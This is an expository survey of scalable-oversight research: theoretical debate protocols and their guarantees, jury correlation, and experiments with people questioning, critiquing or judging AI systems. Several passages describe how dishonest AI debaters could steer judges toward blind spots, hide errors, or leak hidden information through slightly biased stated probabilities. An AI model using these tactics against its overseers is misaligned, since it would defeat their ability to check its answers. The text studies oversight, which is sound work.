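Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice must write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob looks for a false step, and the judge checks only that one. To argue that the number is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to write out a division for every candidate, which is impossible. An honest debater could show that it is not prime by writing out the short Miller-Rabin calculation. The method is called doubly efficient because neither the judge nor the honest debater needs enormous computing power. According to Elasky and colleagues, a dishonest debater gains no advantage even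 from exponential resources.

One version of debate allows for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reprints its rules. At each step, one debater, Alice, states the probability that the next answer is yes, given the answers so far. The debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither controls, to decide which answer the argument continues from. If the other debater, Bob, thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge checks that probability by sampling the judgement many times.

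The permitted error is 1/(4d), where d = 150K and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. Even when K is 1, the error must be within 1/600, and the protocol's formula requires at least 19 million samples of the disputed judgement. The theoretical achievement is that this number stays the same however long the argument is. The constants are there to make the proof work, and an actual system might need far fewer samples.

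The main burden falls on the debaters. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a tree of subclaims. If every claim splits into ten and the tree has six levels, the debaters have to work through a million items, though the judge may need to rule on only one. In the original method, the debaters could skip almost all of them.

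### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol that again splits the argument into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, builds the argument. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
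2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these show that his earlier estimate was off in the direction Alice named, she gains. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 with it.
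5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes a claim that depends on 100 subclaims all being true. Everyone knows that exactly one subclaim is false, but nobody can find it. Bob says that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true and that the whole claim is certainly false, which is consistent. Alice now has to pick a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong, but she cannot find the false one either. She will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's 99% was only one point too low, and earn almost nothing. The debater who made the argument is therefore now the one at a disadvantage when nobody can find its flaw.

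Bob could use the same strategy against an honest Alice whose 100 subclaims are all true, and she would also struggle to prove him wrong. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 100, because a 1% error rate in each can be enough to guarantee that one of them fails. Another argument might conclude that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two-thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies), so ρ is only 4.

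The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the splitting. If Alice can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, each on all but a fraction γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions she can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

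(probability that Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as desired if Bob does enough computation. The second part does not require stability. The protocol thus rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice who loses early can recover once Bob, or finally the human, gives a true figure.

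In the theorem, Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only in a loose sense. Bob may need to consult Alice's strategy a number of times that grows with 2³ᑫ/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, 2³ᑫ is about a billion. If ρ is 4 and d is 10, the payoff difference between right and wrong answers is about one four-millionth, and η has to be even smaller. These are upper limits from a proof, but a training run would have to detect a payoff difference of that size.

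The requirement that Alice know the answers to her own subclaims is also essential. Irving explains that without this requirement, Alice could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that always offers plenty of independent evidence and so appears stable.

The first version of the paper contained an error in this theorem. It defined stability using the probability that one subclaim is true given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision, which uses the error rate of each subclaim separately, as in the definition above.

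### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort differently. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect, in the question and transcript together, to decide every debate about it correctly, though the transcript may contain many more bits.

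They proved that the problems for which this number grows only in proportion to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the procedure use a limited amount of extra information prepared for each length of question. Efficient debate therefore needs very little reading to settle any problem that it can settle at all.

In this form of cross-examination, one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a single mistake. Suppose the computation is a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob chose, one for its output and two for its inputs. In general, log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits are enough, and any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the question needs at least log₂ n. These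 limits are close. Proving that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, well above the best known bound of about 5n.

The result assumes all-powerful debaters, so obfuscated arguments cannot arise. It also counts bits without accounting for how hard each one is to judge. Whether a logic gate gave the right output and whether a research plan is sound are each one bit, but the first takes a moment to decide and the second may take an expert weeks.

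### Checking the argument at random

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, the debate moves to a subclaim that Bob draws at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

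Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support some statistical assumption, and Alice says 66 do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random would reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 do, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

One run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance to 95% and takes at most 191 human judgements, one per run. Checking every item in a three-level tree that splits into 99 at each level would take 970,299 judgements. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. In prover-estimator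 debate, by contrast, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the protection against wrong answers holds only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times. In the example, 95% reliability requires at least 58 consultations by Bob and the judge together. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each argument, not only to the hardest ones.

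When the result is applied to the disputed sum, ρ = 2 because both halves of each split must be right, and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Random checking therefore saves no work over having someone look at every number. The 2018 method needed only one look because Bob had already done the addition and knew where the error was.

The lower limit treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected, as all earlier theory did. Other results in computer science avoid such limits by using a program's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for human judgement. They also discuss work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that removes the need for a second debater under a related robustness condition.

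### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debater can also win with a correct answer and still influence the judge in unrequested ways. Holland and colleagues describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is unsafe, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, though the debate was not about the cause.

They analysed this in doubly-efficient debate. Alice shifts each probability she states slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact that she wants to reveal. If the shift Δ is less than 1/(16d), with d as defined for that protocol, her chance of winning lies between

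(α − 1/100) × 299/300 and α + 1/100 + 1/300,

where α is the probability that the underlying procedure gives a yes. Her results therefore hardly change. Meanwhile, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to h × min(1, Δ²T), where h is the initial uncertainty about that fact and T the number of steps. When K is 1, the largest such shift is about 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 after roughly six million steps. The leak is slow, but it builds up over a long interaction. The theorem measures what someone could extract from the transcript, so it does not show that a human reader would notice the hint or act on it.

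As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object if Alice has consistently shifted her figures in one direction over the last W steps. If she shifts them by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5. The window must be longer than 256 steps to rule out any of the shifts that were too small to affect her results, and longer windows mean more work for the judge.

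### Judges with systematic errors

All these protocols end with a human judgement, and most of the theorems assume that it is right, at least on average over repeated samples. Repeated sampling does not remove systematic mistakes. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. If a judge consistently misjudges 1% of the entries in the list of 1,024 numbers, a dishonest Alice has about ten places to hide an error. A dishonest Bob can send the dispute to a true entry that the judge will reject.

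Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. The classic argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) states it, if one answer is objectively correct and independent jurors each choose it with probability above one half, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority of a nine-person jury is right 90% of the time.

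By the same arithmetic, a jury does worse than a single juror on a question that misleads most people. If each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, a jury of nine is right 27% of the time. A debater who can choose which question the dispute ends on has an incentive to look for one like this. Voudouris therefore argues for juries only when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, and warns that a vote can amplify a shared bias.

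AI jurors may be especially prone to correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models was equivalent to only about two independent judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation c are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges, so a correlation of 0.44 reduces nine to about two. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlation, even when given the right answers.

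Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the analysis in a 2026 paper on judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports their argument that a jury's performance on the worst questions a debater can reach matters, rather than its average performance. It tested juries only on statements the researchers had assigned, so the gains it measured for human voting concern the average case.

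*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the rules of the debate instead. Suppose people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that would survive any errors on up to a fraction ε of questions.

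With the 99 papers and ε = 10%, Bob can overturn nine of the 66 that Alice counts in her favour. This leaves 57, still a majority, so she wins. With the 1,024 numbers, overturning a single entry discredits a correct total. Like the stability condition, the protection also excludes true but fragile arguments.

The hard part is choosing the set of questions over which to measure the fraction people get wrong. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could give them only strange questions from that 1%. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters end on, but they must still assume that people answer those correctly.

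In the discussion of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without right answers to compare against. Irving suggested using larger teams of experts with more time, or raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much the system can tolerate while still making useful progress, rather than by how often people err. Dai also pointed out that the questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overturn every one of them.

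### From theorems to trained models

Irving and colleagues (2018) hoped, as a matter separate from the theorems, that training would produce debaters who play as well as the theorems assume. They worried that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to it when it reappeared. A judge can also trust an unchallenged claim only if the opponent would have challenged a false one, which an opponent early in training would not do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists exploration guarantees, meaning guarantees that training tries out the better strategies, as a requirement alongside good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

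A theorem also cannot establish how often real questions meet its conditions. The number ρ is easy to calculate for a majority vote among 99 papers, but for an argument that a new drug is worth testing or that a piece of software is secure, someone first has to break the argument into subclaims, and people may disagree about which ones matter and how they combine. A theorem cannot show how accurate real judges will be on the questions that trained debaters steer towards, either. UK AISI considers every existing protocol, including prover-estimator debate, insufficient in some way.

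## Experiments in which people question an AI assistant

The simplest way to supervise a more knowledgeable system is to question it until its answer seems trustworthy. Since 2022, several experiments have measured how well people do this. Whether the results look encouraging depends largely on what they are compared with.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues carried out the first sandwiching experiment. Their assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Five people used it to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exams that range from school subjects to professional law and medicine. Another five answered QuALITY questions with a limit of five minutes each, which is too short to read the story, but the assistant had the full text.

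Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and could restart the conversation to clear its earlier replies. They also stated their confidence in each answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
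| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (MMLU) or careful readers (QuALITY) | about 90% (estimate) | 93.5% |

In the best method without people, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a reward model picked the version to use. People who talked to the assistant scored about ten percentage points higher on both tests.

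The figures for people come from four participants per test, because the researchers excluded one person from each group. Without help, the person excluded from the MMLU group scored 84% and the one excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89%, both well above the assistant's best scores. Sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude these two, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that doing so makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help.

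The participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors wouldn't, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. This doesn't seem to have helped them much, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions.

### What people asked, and where it went wrong

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and specific facts before showing it the whole question, and one explained that this kept them from "getting primed" by a false answer. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the replies were consistent. The assistant usually accepted corrections of its mistakes, but it also went along with participants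 who had misunderstood something.

The QuALITY group mostly used the assistant to search the story. They asked it for a quotation that supported its answer and checked that the quotation was real, or searched the text for an unusual word the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun". This worked better for facts than for interpretation. The assistant was more likely to make things up when asked about a story's message.

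Cross-checking an assistant's replies exposes only the errors it makes inconsistently. One participant had to say which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and others. The participant restarted the conversation twice and asked about the options separately. The assistant denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work and praised democratic or "participative" leadership each time, so the participant chose the democratic option. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. Bowman and colleagues print the dialogue as an example of how a model's arguments can mislead.

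People could be very confident in such errors. In the combined vote on MMLU, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions and was wrong on 16 of them, which accounted for most of its 22 errors. Some of this overconfidence may come from the voting formula, which multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they had reached them independently. Individual people answering MMLU questions were 80% confident on average and right 75% of the time.

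### Did the questioning help?

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, re-examines the transcripts. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. In a repeat experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference.

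The researchers suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This strategy would score higher than the person or the assistant alone whenever they know different things, even if the person never catches a mistake. It would stop working as models improve, because there would be fewer and fewer things that people know and the model doesn't.

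The length of the conversations is weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions may lead to more discussion. Suppose people get 95% of easy questions right after two messages, while on hard questions they get 40% right alone and 60% right after eight messages. Right answers would then come from shorter conversations on average, even though questioning the assistant raised accuracy on the hard questions by 20 points. The published analysis does not adjust for difficulty. Since all four participants answered the same questions, a better test would compare long and short conversations about the same question.

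The accuracy figures offer another check. Suppose that people know a share k of the answers for certain and guess among four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then

k + (1 − k)/4,

which equals the observed 57% on MMLU when k is about 0.43. If they answer those questions themselves and defer on the other 57%, where the assistant is also right 57% of the time, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.76.

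The actual result was 75%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives a prediction of 72%, and the actual result was 77%. If the assistant did as well in conversation as with its best method, the predictions rise to 80% and 77%.

So selective deference could account for the whole improvement on MMLU. But the calculation favors that explanation, because it assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer and that the assistant does equally well on questions people find hard. If the assistant does worse on those, something else, possibly good questioning, must explain some of the improvement. On QuALITY, people could also check the assistant's claims against the story, which let them catch errors without already knowing the answer.

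### Questions that people cannot answer alone

Recchia's team then ran an experiment in which people would know few of the answers. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. People stated a probability for each option before and after talking to the model, and their instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment.

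*Confirmation bias* reports that people working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Half the participants only talked with the model, and they reached 69%, significantly below the model's own 75%. Before their conversation, the other half read arguments that the model had written for both options, a kind of one-turn debate. They reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy or the first group's.

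The 192 participants each saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. Their overall accuracy implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

Good questioning produced 40 of the 72 successes. In these cases, which make up about a fifth of the model's errors, people found a contradiction in its replies or pieced the right answer together from several of them. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, people seem to have clicked the wrong button, looked the answer up, known it already or been lucky. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

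The two-sided arguments did make people more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, with no clear loss of accuracy on the others. This result is promising because those cases matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned to test for it.

### Showing people a critique

An AI system can point out possible flaws to people so that they don't have to think of the right questions themselves. William Saunders, Catherine Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticise summaries of texts, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques helped with ordinary mistakes and with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. However, the models sometimes correctly classified an answer as poor without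 producing a critique that explained why.

Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To make training examples, people inserted bugs into code and described them as a reviewer would. The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to change correct code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

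In that case, people improved on the AI system's work by rejecting false alarms, not by spotting flaws it had missed. Rejecting a false alarm is easier when the critique points to a particular line that a programmer can check. *Confirmation bias* describes another weakness of AI critics, citing a 2025 finding by Sinha and colleagues that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one from scratch.

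The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested a related kind of help on questions that are harder to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, with a warning that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written for each answer to help them check whether its argument was sound. For the Lojban question about crying at a funeral, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

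The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, people without them 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the lists did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each right answer.

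Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored exactly 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored close to that. Ten others who searched the web without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two got 50% and 58%. Ten people is a small sample, but the results hint that seeing the answer moved strong and weak researchers towards the same score.

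### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The most worrying result was that people were, on average, even more confident in GPT-4's 12 wrong answers after their research than before. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. People may have become more confident whenever they confirmed part of GPT-4's argument, even a part that did not settle the question. If a legal argument rests on five statements and only the last is false, someone who checks only the first three will find them all true.

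A person who searches for objections to a claim and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it, because the search might have revealed an error. But averaged over many false claims, good evidence should lower a careful reader's confidence. If confidence rises on average, either people weighed the evidence badly or the evidence was misleading. The evidence may have been misleading here, because GPT-4 had answered the 12 questions incorrectly and may have learned the same misconceptions that appear on the web. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a larger group to investigate the same questions without first seeing the AI's answer.

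### When the AI is better than the person

The pattern in these experiments is also common outside scalable oversight. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

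On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the review used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for two tasks. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks at which the AI is better.

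Combining a person and an AI does not always fail, despite the average result. Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and the few that involved creating something, such as text or images, had better results. In nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision, and few let the person and the AI each handle the parts they were best at. Most also predate today's chatbots, so people often received a recommendation they could not question. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

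### A medical trial with chatbots

Conversation can also cause problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical situations such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

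When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

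Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. Even when a model named a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were relevant, and people were little better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

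The comparison on naming conditions favours a model that lists many conditions, because one match was enough to be counted correct and people named only 1.3 on average. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, so its smaller gap is easier to interpret. The 2024 models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

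People with medical training may do better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, but we would also expect a large improvement if they simply copied a good model's answer.

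Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated results for naming conditions also had no relationship to the real ones, so they did not show which situations people would find difficult. An oversight method that works on simulated users may therefore fail with real ones in ways that the simulation does not predict.

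### Breaking a task into small decisions

If people leave out important information, the AI system can ask the questions instead. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed such a system in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* for people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. The questioning is meant to produce a requirements document, which describes what a programmer or a coding model should build.

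1. The user describes the website in a sentence or two, and the system divides the work into a tree of topics. The five main branches are the product's purpose, its core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the design of the user's experience.
2. For each small topic, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
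3. The system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree in light of them. Someone who wants a site only for browsing, for instance, need not answer questions about payments.
4. When no topics remain, a model writes the document from the accumulated preferences.

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues had language models write requirements documents based on 37 real websites. Each document represented what an imaginary user wanted. Another model judged which of its requirements appeared in the document the system produced, and the score was the share that did.

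| Model writing the document | No questions to the user | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation, from 35.9% to 55.4%. That baseline was easy to beat because ordinary conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than asking the user no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the gain was 9 percentage points for Gemini, 19 for GPT-5 and 2 for Claude.

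The model DeepSeek-R1 simulated all the users in this table, and it could see the complete document that the system was trying to reconstruct. Real customers rarely have such a detailed plan in mind, and may change their preferences when they see the options. In a check on 272 questions, human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the simulator matched the answers they agreed on 68% of the time. This shows that the simulator gave fairly realistic answers to single questions, but the check didn't test whether whole conversations with real users would turn out the same way.

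The researchers hired one person, a non-expert, to use the system for ten websites. The documents improved as the person answered more questions, but this small test did not compare the system with ordinary conversation. It also showed how a user can start deferring to the model again. In a printed exchange about a tool for monitoring website speed, the system marked some options as "recommended", and the person accepted the recommendation on two of three questions. Accepting a good recommendation is sensible, but it means the model has made the decision.

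Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. When they rewarded it only for avoiding questions that simulated users answered with "don't care", the average score rose slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised it to 55.9%. The simulated users' reactions alone were therefore a usable but weak training signal.

The method helps people say what they want, which is a different problem from checking whether a model has delivered it. A user can approve every choice about a site's security and still not know whether the finished code is secure. The researchers warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding, and say it is not meant for safety-critical work.

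### Comparing people with plain deference

Experiments in which people question an AI assistant should compare their accuracy with that of people working alone and with the accuracy they would get by accepting every answer the assistant gives, since accepting everything provides no oversight. If a model is right 75% of the time, its right answers outnumber its wrong ones three to one, so people improve on it only if they are more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. In the experiment with 192 people, participants corrected about 38% of the wrong answers and changed about 18% of the right ones to wrong ones, a ratio of about two.

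The baseline also has to use the model well, because a conversation may improve an answer only by giving the model more opportunity to reason, which it could do without a person. Recchia's team found a possible example when they gave GPT-3.5 one participant's unusually long conversations to imitate. Its accuracy on similar questions rose from 75% to 84.9%, and *Confirmation bias* attributes this to the extra reasoning rather than to skill in the participant's questions. This was the best result for any participant, so luck may also have contributed.

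When people already know some of the answers, a second baseline should have them answer those questions themselves and accept the assistant's answers to the rest. People must do better than this baseline to show that they can tell good answers from bad ones on questions they could not have answered alone.

However, researchers need to consider how serious each kind of mistake is as well as average accuracy. If a model is right 99% of the time and causes serious harm the other 1%, a supervisor who always defers to it will be 99% accurate. A supervisor who catches half of the model's errors but wrongly rejects 2% of its good answers will be less accurate, but may be well worth having if a wrongly rejected answer only needs a second look.

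Few experiments have met even the basic standard. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reports no known published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant.

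## Experiments in which people judge debates

In a debate, an opponent can point out mistakes that a person questioning a single assistant might never think to ask about. The first researchers to test this used people as both debaters and judges, because AI systems could not yet argue well enough.

### Debates between people

Real judges have biases and limited patience. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments could settle how people would behave. They wanted AI systems to do the debating eventually, but considered machine learning "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks", so they proposed that people play both debaters in the meantime. Researchers could run these social science experiments without expertise in machine learning. Irving and Askell were then at OpenAI, which was starting the research and hiring social scientists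 for it.

They also argued that each question needs a known right answer, a plausible wrong answer, and a full argument for the right answer that is too long to fit into the debate. If the whole argument fit, the judge could check it, and the experiment would not show whether a judge can rely on seeing only part of an argument.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on OpenAI's trials in 2020. People debated physics problems with counterintuitive answers, many of them from the book *Thinking Physics*. The debaters had no source to quote, and the judge could not question them. Michael and colleagues describe the trials as small experiments on the limits of debate when the debaters argue as well as possible, so the trials do not provide an accuracy figure to compare with later work.

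The trials were more useful for developing the rules of debate. Barnes and Christiano had debaters split a claim into parts and argue about one of them, and added cross-examination. In the same work they found the problem of obfuscated arguments, which neither rule solved.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues used the reading test QuALITY in two studies published in 2022. Judges had 90 seconds with the full story and also saw arguments for two possible answers. In one study each debater made a single argument, and in the other each could also reply once. Neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

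### A positive result with a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used the same reading test in 2023 and found that debate did help. They hired 19 people to take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, and six were on the research team. The judge could not see the story and had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. A consultant, who argued alone, had twice as much space, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

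The 2018 proposal had the judge rule against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest people sometimes misread a story. They asked judges only how likely each answer was to be right. Judges still tended to punish obvious lies. In at least one debate, the debater arguing for the right answer lied, thinking it would help.

Judges competed for the best average score. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of p, after asking for t further rounds, scored

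log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who answers 50% straight away scores −1. A judge who says 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so confident mistakes lose many more points than confident correct answers. The formula also leads judges to stop once another round no longer seems worth the penalty.

| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
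| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
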